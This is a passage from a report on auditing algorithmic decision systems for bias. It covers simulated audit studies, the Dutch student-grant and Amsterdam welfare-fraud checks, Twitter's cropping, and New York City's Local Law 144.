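| Reducing the gap with a separate threshold for each group | Narrowed the gap in 48 of 48 runs | No failures in this test, but it requires knowing each patient's group |
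| Recalibrating the scores for each group | Improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs | Narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs and widened it in 28 |
| Monitoring for a growing gap | Detected 40 of 48 planted changes | Missed 8 changes and raised 27 false alarms |

The failure to find the cause is the most worrying because it produces no warning. The diagnostic changes certain features in a patient's record and checks whether the model's prediction changes. It also checks how much the predictions differ from the recorded diagnoses. In the 48 failed cases, the model was at fault, but the researchers gave the diagnostic unrelated features to change. It reported no material disparity in 36 cases and attributed the problem to the quality of the records in the other 12. A hospital that trusted those 12 results would correct its records while the model kept making the same errors. An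 audit that reports no problem should therefore list the features examined and explain why the auditor chose them.

The diagnostic could also identify only one cause at a time. When the researchers planted a faulty model and faulty records together, it attributed the problem to the model in 21 runs and to the records in 27. Nothing in the output showed that there was a second fault.

The repair results show the risk of checking only one measure. Recalibration made the scores more accurate as probabilities in most runs, but it was as likely to widen the gap in error rates as to narrow it. Separate thresholds cut the average gap between insurance groups from 51 points to 22 without reducing overall accuracy by more than the 4% the researchers allowed.

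All 27 false alarms occurred in one of the three simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed changes in another. The diseases were the same in each population, but the gap fluctuated differently from one window of 1,200 patients to the next. Three populations are too few to estimate how often errors would be concentrated like this, and none of the study's numbers describe real patients. But the pattern suggests that an alarm setting chosen for one hospital may be wrong for another.

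### Audits in artificial cities

In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) asked whether a regulator could publish one unfairness threshold and apply it everywhere. They simulated cities, made the decision system fair in some and unfair in others, and counted how often an audit got the right answer. Each main test used about 500 cities of 800 residents, with a protected group concentrated in certain areas.

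The audit compares pairs of residents with similar qualifications, after removing any advantage in their records that comes from where they live. A pair adds to the unfairness score if the resident of the area with more protected-group members gets the bad outcome and the other resident doesn't. Pairs count for more if the two people are very similar or their areas are very different.

Even a fair system will produce some of these pairs by chance, so its score will be above zero by an amount that depends on the city. For example, loan defaults might cluster in one district because a local employer closed. If the protected group happens to live there, the score will be high even though the lender treats equally qualified people alike. In another city, the defaults might cluster in a different district, and the score would be lower.

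The researchers set a threshold that the scores of 5% of fair cities would exceed if outcomes did not cluster. They then applied it to fair cities where outcomes clustered for harmless reasons, and compared it with a threshold calculated separately for each city. To calculate a city's threshold, the auditor fits a model of a fair system to the city's data, uses it to generate 499 sets of outcomes, and checks how high their scores usually are.

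| | Borrowed threshold | City's own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fair cities wrongly flagged, realistic audit | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair cities detected, realistic audit | 27.4% | 22.4% |
| Fair cities wrongly flagged, ideal audit | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| Unfair cities detected, ideal audit | 68.4% | 43.8% |

The auditor knew the exact make-up of each area and each person's true qualifications in the ideal audit, but had to estimate them in the realistic one. The borrowed threshold did worse in the ideal audit, so poor estimates can't have caused its errors.

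Two of the cities illustrate what went wrong. The researchers chose them to make the point, so they aren't typical.

| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| Verdict with the borrowed threshold | Flagged | Not flagged |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with its own threshold | Not flagged | Flagged |

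The fair city has the higher score, so any single threshold that flags City B will also flag City A.

Auditing more people does little to reduce false flags. In the ideal audit, the borrowed threshold wrongly flagged 25.0% of fair cities with 400 residents, 21.0% with 800 and 17.8% with 1,600. A larger sample makes each city's score more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between cities, which made up 54% of the variation in scores with 400 residents and 80% with 1,600.

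Even with the better method, a pass is weak evidence that a city is fair. The realistic audit missed more than three quarters of the unfair cities, although the unfairness was substantial. Among equally qualified people, the odds of a bad outcome were about 3.5 times as high in an area where everyone belonged to the protected group as in one where nobody did. If half of all cities were unfair in this way, a city that passed would still have about a 45% chance of being unfair. A city that the audit flagged would have about an 87% chance, so a regulator could reasonably act on a flag.

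Calculating a separate threshold also requires the auditor to judge how much regional clustering a fair system may show. An auditor who allows none will mistake harmless clustering for discrimination, an error that wrongly flagged 15.9% of fair cities in the ideal audit. But if the auditor allows too much, they will dismiss real discrimination as harmless clustering. When the researchers allowed clustering at about half the distance used in the main tests, the share of unfair cities detected fell from 46.6% to 14.6%, while false flags barely changed.

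An auditor can't tell from data alone which clustering is legitimate, so Jafta and colleagues want the regulator to decide before anyone looks at the outcomes. Otherwise an auditor could adjust the setting until the system passed. They also recommend reporting the verdict under neighbouring settings. The choice of setting matters more in large audits, because a model that only roughly describes a fair city becomes easier to reject as the data grow. At the setting used in the main tests, the share of fair cities wrongly flagged in the ideal audit rose from 5.0% with 400 residents to 10.2% with 1,600.

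## Tracing an unequal error rate to its cause

In the invented fraud check, the system flags honest people in group B about seven times as often as honest people in group A. From this, the agency can see whom the system harms, but not what to repair. The fault could be in what the software predicts, the records it learned from, the facts it uses about each person, the threshold, the staff or the appeals process. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights notes that it is difficult to pinpoint where algorithmic discrimination arises, according to *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the Dutch university newspaper Cursor. An auditor can make this easier by testing one stage at a time.

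### A test for each stage

| Stage | Test | Pattern if the fault is here |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Compare flagged people with people chosen at random | Flagged people have the property hardly more often than the others, whatever their group |
| Target | Judge the same scores against another measure of the programme's goal | The gap is small by one measure and large by the other |
| Training records | Have reviewers recheck old cases without seeing the original decision, then retrain the model on the corrected cases | The old records are wrong more often for one group, and the gap shrinks after retraining |
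| Input features | Give everyone the same value for one feature and rescore them | One group's scores move much more than the other's |
| Threshold | Keep the scores and recalculate the error rates at other thresholds | The gap is large at the current threshold and small at others |
| Staff | Compare people from different groups who have the same score | Staff act on one group's flags more often |
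| Appeals | Recheck a random sample of final decisions, including ones nobody appealed | The organisation corrects its mistakes about one group and lets its mistakes about the other stand |

It makes sense to check first whether the system works for anyone. If 10% of all claims are fraudulent and about 10% of flagged claims are too, the agency would find as much fraud by picking claims at random. Closing the gap in error rates between groups would only spread useless investigations more evenly, so the agency should switch the system off.

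Faults in the target and in the training records can look alike, because both teach the software the wrong thing. The records may accurately measure the wrong outcome, as in the health study, where spending was a poor measure of illness. Records of the right outcome may also contain errors, for instance because caseworkers marked honest claims as fraudulent. If accurate records include too few people from one group, adding more of them should reduce that group's errors. A developer can also give some records more weight in training, as Amsterdam did with the welfare model examined in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

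A feature that raises one group's risk scores isn't necessarily a fault, since it may predict the outcome. The auditor needs to check, ideally in a random sample, whether the outcome is more common among people with that feature. It is simpler to test whether the threshold causes the gap in error rates. In the COMPAS data, error rates differed widely between the races at every threshold, so moving the threshold would not have removed the gap.

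The last two tests cover more than the software because, as the European Data Protection Board (2024) notes in an auditing checklist, a very accurate model may still prove harmful when an auditor examines the whole process. An auditor also needs to keep looking after finding one fault. In the KAISEN tests, the diagnostic identified only one cause even when the researchers had planted two. Comparing the groups after each stage helps avoid this mistake because it shows how much each stage adds to the gap.

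### The Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant. In 2024, the difference for vocational students was about €206 a month. From 2012 to June 2023, the government agency DUO used a scoring rule to help decide whose address to check. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) explains that students scored higher if they were young, lived near their parents or attended a "lower" type of education. The rule multiplied scores by 1.2 for the most basic vocational courses and by 0.8 for university. A score of 60 or more meant high risk, so a student with 60 points before weighting would be high risk on one of those vocational courses (72 points) but average risk at university (48 points).

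The developers had written the rule from experience and "common sense", so there were no training records to examine. Staff worked down the list from the highest scores and chose students for unannounced home visits. If DUO found it plausible that a student didn't live at the registered address, it reclaimed the extra money and could add a fine.

In June 2023, journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students represented by lawyers in these cases had a migration background, meaning that they or a parent was born abroad. DUO commissioned the non-profit Algorithm Audit to investigate, but had no records of students' backgrounds. The consultancy PwC, hired by the education ministry, looked at neighbourhoods instead. It concluded that staff had probably checked students in areas with many migrants more often than expected from their risk scores, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen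 controle uitwonendenbeurs*, the education minister's November 2024 letter to parliament.

The national statistics office then supplied the missing information as totals for groups of students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to compare students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin at each stage. The main results are for 2014, the last year in which all types of students received the grant.

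| Outcome | Rate for students with a non-European background ÷ rate for students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The rule labelled the student high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 |
| Staff selected the student, among those labelled high risk | 5.5 |
| Staff selected the student, among those labelled low risk | 1.8 |
| The student had a visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |
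| DUO upheld the student's objection | About 1 |

The rule doubled these students' chance of a high-risk label, mainly because they were more likely to be on basic vocational courses and to live near their parents. But the manual selection added more to the gap than the rule did. If staff had selected the same share of each group within the high-risk band, and likewise within the low-risk band, the ratio after selection could not have been higher than 2.0. Some of the actual ratio of 5.5 may come from differences in score within the high-risk band, since staff started with the highest scores.

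Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were biased and did not investigate how the manual selection produced the gap. The instructions are a likely cause. Staff were supposed to skip student housing and consider whether a student was registered with relatives or in a home with many residents for its size. An auditor could test each instruction like an input feature by dropping it and counting who would then be selected.

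The ratio for visits that found no misuse is lower than the ratio for selection. If both ratios compare shares of each whole group, visits to students with a non-European background more often ended in a finding of misuse. That doesn't show that these students cheated more, because DUO needed only a plausible suspicion and nobody could check whether the visits were fair. The random sample was also too small to compare misuse between the groups.

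The random samples did help answer whether the rule worked for anyone. According to the minister's letter, age and education level did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance predicted misuse to some extent, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. Giving both groups equal scores would therefore still have left DUO with a mostly unjustified rule. DUO switched to random checks in 2023. A Dutch state commission has since advised the whole government to check people at random or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

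### Looking for the harmed group without group labels

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an auditor could have found the harmed students without knowing anyone's background. The researchers gave a clustering program the education type, age, distance and risk label of 214,599 students from 2014. The program repeatedly split the cluster in which the labels varied most, and ended with three clusters. The researchers used 80% of the data to find the clusters and the rest to test the differences between them.

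In one cluster, 50% of students had a high-risk label, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. Its members were more often vocational students who lived near their parents. The researchers used the statistics office's totals to estimate that 41% of this cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other two.

This is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. DUO's rule calculated the risk label from the same three characteristics that the program used to form clusters, so the program was likely to rediscover the rule. Anyone who read the rule could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would score high. The method may be more useful for a complicated model whose logic nobody can read. Even then, an auditor would need outside information to learn that a cluster contains many people with a migration background.

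The clusters also differ in how often the rule flagged students, not in how often it was wrong. DUO had true outcomes only for the 3,179 students it had manually reviewed.

### Checking the compensation figures

Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* reports that the government announced on 11 November 2024 that it would pay €61 million to more than 10,000 students. Holstege and colleagues also give the €61 million. The minister's letter gives 10,000 as the expected number of students, so "about 10,000" is safer than the "more than 10,000" often found in reports on the scandal.

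The two figures work out at about €6,100 per student, which is roughly two years of reclaimed grants at €2,000 a year plus a 50% fine, the maximum for a first offence. The minister reversed every fine and reclaim that followed from the old selection process, and acknowledged that this would also compensate students who had deliberately misused the grant, so 10,000 is not the number of false positives. This was because a court had thrown out the evidence in one case in October 2024 on the grounds that the selection was discriminatory, and the minister expected other courts to do the same.

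### Auditing a single hiring decision

Comparing stages can locate a fault, but it can't tell a rejected applicant whether the fault changed their own result. In August 2026, Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposed a way to test individual decisions. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their close proxies, meaning features that partly reveal them. The auditor then changes these to the values of the most favoured group, leaves the person's qualifications alone, and scores the person again:

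shift = original score − score with the proxies neutralised.

In one example, a woman's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, which turned a rejection into an acceptance. The method also uses a simplified linear copy of the model to estimate how much each proxy contributed. The three named proxies, for sex, age and race, account for only 21.5 of the 38 points, so this breakdown is much less reliable than the change in score.

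Barach tested the method on models trained for the study, using census data on income and ProPublica's COMPAS data. In the census test, neutralising the proxies changed 8.0% of decisions, and 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the people harmed this way, compared with 6% if the auditor reviewed members of disadvantaged groups. But an auditor who has the scores from before and after neutralising doesn't need to rank the decisions, because the scores already identify everyone whose rejection would have become an acceptance.

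The method misses proxies that the auditor doesn't list. Correcting every changed decision in the census test raised women's impact ratio from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8. In the COMPAS test, the ratio for Black defendants rose only from 0.65 to 0.70. Barach attributes the remaining gaps to features the study treated as legitimate, such as education and working hours in the census data.

These were also fairly easy tests, because the models used race directly, and those for the census data also used sex. DUO's rule had no field for migration background, so an auditor would have had to list education type and distance as proxies. The evidence that they were proxies came from the statistics office. The method is therefore better for measuring the effect of a suspected proxy than for discovering one.

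### How users found the skew in Twitter's cropping

People affected by a system sometimes notice a problem that auditors didn't think to test. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes one such case, involving the software Twitter used to crop image previews. In September 2020, a white user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on a video call, and the preview showed only him. When he swapped their positions, the preview still showed only him.

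Other users then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the cause, so the user swapped the ties and got the same result. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before deploying it, but Shen and colleagues argue that the company hadn't anticipated how people would use it. Twitter then promised to rely less on automated cropping.

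Swapping positions or ties is a paired test, which is a good way to rule out simple explanations. But users chose which pictures to try and which results to share, so their posts can't show how often the problem occurred. An auditor would need a planned sample of images to measure that.

Public attention is also a poor guide to how serious a problem is. In January 2019, a user had noticed that the same software cropped out the heads of two women in a picture but not those of two men. Few people joined in, and little changed. Booking.com users showed that a hotel given the lowest mark for everything still scored 2.5 out of 10, but their finding attracted little publicity. Yelp's critics got much more publicity for an accusation of bias that they never proved. Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because business owners' livelihoods were at stake and Yelp's forums let them organise.

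### Complaints and overturned appeals

An overturned appeal is usually better evidence than a complaint, because someone has examined the facts. Sorting overturned decisions by reason can help locate the fault. Many wrong addresses would suggest bad records, while many reversals from one office would suggest a problem with its staff.

The DUO investigation began with evidence of this kind, and the lawyers' figures correctly suggested a disparity. In the years that Algorithm Audit examined, 79–85% of the students who objected had a non-European background. The lawyers' figure of 97.6% is higher partly because it includes European migration backgrounds, and the lawyers' clients may not have been typical. DUO could have acted sooner. Amnesty International found that it had failed to properly investigate several credible warnings between 2010 and 2023, including some from its own employees.

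Algorithm Audit found no bias in the objection process, because DUO upheld objections equally often for students of every origin. That result is reassuring only if the original decisions were equally sound for every group. If DUO had made more mistakes about one group, a fair process should have upheld a larger share of that group's objections.

Appeals undercount mistakes because many people never appeal. Suppose that in the invented fraud check, 8 of the 10 people wrongly flagged in group A appeal, but only 4 of the 18 in group B do, and all 12 win. The agency will see twice as many overturned decisions in group A, even though more people were wrongly flagged in group B. People a system wrongly passes over are even less likely to appeal, since they may not know it assessed them.

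In the DUO case, journalists reported that the agency had accused almost 10,000 students over a decade. More than 6,000 objected, and about a fifth of them succeeded. Students also won about a quarter of nearly 1,500 court cases. Students therefore overturned roughly 1,600 decisions at most, and nearly 4,000 never objected. One medical student told Amnesty International that DUO had wrongly accused her, but she had missed the six-week deadline. Two others lost in court and were too tired to continue.

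These cases support the serious objection that relying on complaints leaves the work of finding faults to people with little time, money or legal help. Paying them would help a little. Twitter later set up a reward programme for people who found bias, but Shen and colleagues point out that such programmes depend heavily on participants with technical skills.

It is fairer to treat complaints as an early warning and make the auditee pay for the investigation, including a recheck of a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. It is also fairer for the auditee to correct mistakes without waiting for requests. When the Dutch minister announced the repayments, about 80 court cases were pending and DUO had received only 23 requests to reopen closed cases. The minister chose to repay all of the roughly 10,000 students, whether or not they had asked.

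## Auditing again once the system is in use: Amsterdam's welfare check

A system that passes its tests can still fail later if the applicants, staff or software change, and an auditor who tests only once will miss this. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, reports that there is still little evidence on how public systems behave in use. One well-documented case is Smart Check, a welfare system that Amsterdam tested, corrected, tried on real applicants in 2023 and then withdrew.

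### What Smart Check did

In Amsterdam, caseworkers check welfare applications for irregularities and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted software to take over the caseworkers' screening so that the city could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations.

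The developers trained a model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, number of addresses and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. A false positive here is a flagged application that did not warrant an investigation.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group who are wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a wrongful investigation harms the applicant and that every group should bear that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

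### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

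An auditor who looked only at the false discovery rate would conclude that the model was biased against Dutch applicants, because its flags were wrong more often for them. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the other measures, but the size of the gap varied. Their false positive share was 29% higher than that of Dutch applicants, and their false positive rate was 70% higher.

The measures give different results because the groups have different base rates. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of applications that did not warrant investigation, 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. Even if the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, a non-Dutch applicant whose application did not warrant investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The false positive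 rate therefore better describes the risk to these applicants.

But the city's measure is easier to calculate because staff only need to check the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also depends on how many unflagged applications were in order. The two measures also nearly agree when few applications warrant investigation. For two groups with base rates of 5% and 10%, equal false positive shares would mean false positive rates that differ by only about 6% in relative terms.

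The base rates behind these figures, 47% and 60%, are surprisingly high compared with the roughly 7% of people flagged by the city's old process. They look closer to the rate in the training records, where staff had labelled over half the cases as worth investigating, but Lighthouse Reports doesn't identify the dataset it used. The figures illustrate how the verdict depends on the measure, but they probably overstate how often the model would wrongly flag an ordinary applicant.

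### A trial without consequences, and a correction

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

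The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before they automate a process. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often.

The developers then tried to remove the nationality gap by reweighting the training records, which means counting some records more heavily than others. Suppose staff labelled 40 of 100 people with a Western nationality as worth investigating, and 60 of 100 people with a non-Western nationality. The developers would count the 40 Western cases with that label and the 40 non-Western cases without it 1.25 times each, and all the others 0.83 times. Each group would then count as having 50 cases worth investigating, so the model would be less likely to treat features associated with nationality as warning signs.

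If caseworkers had been too suspicious of migrants, reweighting compensates for that on average, but it doesn't correct any individual label. If the difference between the groups was real, reweighting trains the model to ignore that difference.

The correction seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the city's tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, because the city had corrected only for nationality.

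The correction also made the model less fair to full-time parents. They already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and the reweighting widened the gap. The city told reporters that its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found the gap because it asked for results by parenthood.

### Closing one gap need not widen another

The reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports concludes from this that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. But the impossibility results prove only that an imperfect system can't satisfy certain definitions all at once when base rates differ. Such a system can still get closer to satisfying all of them.

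For example, the first model wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 177 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. Suppose better information allowed it to clear 60 of those Dutch applicants and 70 of those non-Dutch applicants without missing any more cases that warranted investigation.

| Measure | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 17.5 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 3.7 points |
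| False positive share | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 12.0 points |

All four gaps shrink because the model makes fewer mistakes. Reweighting adds no new information about applicants, so it is more likely to narrow one gap while widening another. The larger gap for parents was a side effect of this particular correction rather than a mathematical inevitability, and the developers might have avoided it if they had measured it.

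### The 2023 pilot

The city then piloted the corrected model on new applications. Most accounts date the pilot from April 2023 to July or August, although Lighthouse Reports says it started in June. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Staff completed a six-question checklist before deciding whether to pass a flagged application to an investigator, so 408 is not the number of investigations. One question asked about the applicant's residence status, which could have brought nationality back into the process even though the model didn't use it.

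The biases now ran in the opposite direction.

| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased while the flags were hardly more accurate than under the old process. But according to Çapkurt, the city's own evaluation found that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research portal, also reports that false positives fell.

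It is hard to say who is right without knowing how caseworkers would have handled the same applications. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced the old screening, leaving the city nothing to compare the model with. In Çapkurt's account, staff checked applications that the model had already flagged. They knew about the flags, so their checks don't provide an independent comparison.

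### What could explain the results

The number of flags is the easiest result to explain. More than half the training cases were worth investigating, so the model learned to expect problems far more often than they occur among ordinary applicants. If only the mix of cases differs between training and use, an auditor can correct a score with

true odds = score's odds × (odds of a problem in use / odds of a problem in training).

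A score of 0.56 has odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. If 50% of the training cases and 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, the true odds for an ordinary application with that score are 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This is a rough estimate, because 7% is the share caseworkers flagged and nobody knows the true base rate. But it supports Lighthouse Reports' view that the threshold was too low.

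A low threshold doesn't easily explain why the biases reversed. The city could have tested this explanation by recalculating the pilot's false positive shares at higher thresholds, since staff had checked everyone who would still have been flagged. Lighthouse Reports couldn't do this because it had only total counts at the threshold the city used.

Overcorrection may also explain part of the nationality gap, but not all of it, because the reweighted model had shown almost no gap before the pilot. The reweighting is even less likely to have caused the reversal between men and women, since the developers didn't reweight by sex. Something else probably changed, such as the applicants or the way staff judged them.

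The labels are a plausible source of error, since the city admitted that deciding whether a case is worth investigating is partly subjective. If staff cleared Dutch applicants and women more readily, more of the flags on those groups would count as false positives. This would fit the pilot's results, which match the caseworkers' biases, but it wouldn't explain why the first model showed the opposite pattern when staff checked its flags. A blind second review of a sample would show how much the labels depend on who assigns them.

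Finally, the gap between men and women could be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% difference would then mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. The 95% confidence interval for women's risk of being wrongly flagged would run from about 6% lower than men's to 57% higher. Reliably detecting a true gap of this size would take about 2,700 applicants of each sex, more than three times as many as the pilot had.

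This may be why accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports describes new biases, whereas Openresearch.amsterdam describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. Both are defensible, because the observed gaps did reverse but the pilot was probably too small to show that the model would keep treating women worse. The published totals support the explanation that the threshold was too low, but they aren't enough to distinguish changes in the applicants from inconsistent labels or chance.

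### Testing before, during and after use

Amsterdam's trial without consequences is worth copying because it revealed a large bias before the model could harm anyone. But staff checked only the flagged applications. To estimate how many problems the model missed, the city also needed to run a blind check on a random sample of the others, as the UK does with benefit requests.

During a pilot, the old process should keep running on some applications. The simplest way is to assign applications at random to caseworkers or the model, and have the same reviewers check samples from both without knowing which process handled each application. If both processes wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, the cause would probably be the applicants or the reviewers. If only the model did, the model would be the likely cause.

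The auditor should repeat the tests after every change to the model, threshold or staff instructions, including for groups that the change wasn't meant to affect. Repeating the tests in Amsterdam would have revealed the effect on parents, if the city had included parenthood in them. The published results also need updating. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check was last changed in September 2025 and marks the system as out of use, but it still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

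Periodic testing is also one of the conditions that the Dutch data protection authority set in October 2024 for public bodies that profile people without a specific law allowing it. Çapkurt explains that these bodies must investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and check regularly whether it occurs anyway. The government accepted the conditions two months later.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

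The city would continue only if it could rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No audit can do that, as Çapkurt points out, so the city needed to decide how much bias was acceptable. Its court of audit had recommended discussing with the city council how much certainty to require for algorithms in general. The city agreed in a letter dated 10 October 2023, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, and planned the discussion for the first half of 2024, by which time the pilot was over.

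A workable stopping rule needs a measure, a limit and a minimum number of cases. Suppose the city had decided that no group's false positive share should be more than 25% higher than another's. In the example above, the range for women runs from 6% lower to 57% higher, so the pilot could not show whether the model exceeded that limit. The rule therefore also has to cover unclear results. One reasonable option is to return to testing without consequences until there is enough data.

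Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's rate of applications, that would have brought the total to roughly the 5,400 people needed in the example. The city could have scored those applications in the background while caseworkers chose whom to investigate, so the longer test would not have required acting on a possibly biased model's scores.

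Checking the results repeatedly also increases the risk of a false alarm. An auditor who tests for a gap at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points has about a 14% chance of finding one at least once when none exists. Using a stricter threshold at each check prevents this increase. The city may still prefer to pause the system at the first warning, because a wrongful investigation can harm an applicant much more than a pause would harm the city.

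### An audit that relied on the city

European data protection law prevented the city from giving Lighthouse Reports individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data. The city returned aggregate counts for eight demographic breakdowns on three datasets, for the model before and after reweighting. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the journalists know of.

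Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that the city had altered the numbers, though it could have. The results largely matched the city's internal reports, some of which were unflattering.

A more serious problem is that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. It couldn't recreate how it had originally split the records into training and test cases. If some of the new test cases came from the original training set, the model would look better on them than it was. The results for the corrected model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were similar. An audited organization can prevent this by saving the exact data, code and model behind each published result.

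### Whether the city should have built it

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped the system would save €2.4 million a year.

On one view, the audit worked as it should. The city looked for harm, found signs of it and stopped using the system after a few months, whereas the Dutch student-grant checks ran for over a decade. The tests also gave the city its first evidence of bias in its caseworkers' decisions.

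Others think the city should never have started. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory committee that included welfare recipients, called for the project to end. The city stopped it 20 months later. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the results for migrants overall could still leave migrant women worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Amnesty International (2023) argues that it is practically impossible to build such systems without bias.

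Amnesty's argument also applies to caseworkers, so on its own it doesn't show that people should do the screening. The council's argument about proportionality is stronger, and equal error rates would not have answered it. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, which would be about 47 of the 1,582 in the pilot. Even if the model had caught all of them, 361 of the 408 applications it flagged would not have been fraudulent. Some of those contained errors that the city had good reason to correct, but it could have looked for errors without treating applicants as suspects.

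Ending the pilot also did nothing about the caseworkers' bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that the city had gone back to a process that had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

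## New York City's compulsory bias audits

Amsterdam tested its welfare check voluntarily, but New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to have it independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing this requirement, Local Law 144, in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial software.

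### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants or employees seeking promotion, if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its rules. Software meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on a score and 60% on an interview would normally be exempt. So would one that uses software only to find people who haven't applied yet.

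For each covered tool, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool only produces scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The employer must publish these figures with the size of each group, the source of the data, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify applicants who live in the city. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts as a separate violation.

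Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on the results. One sample audit in the city's rules covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. The employer might still be violating anti-discrimination law, which a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces.

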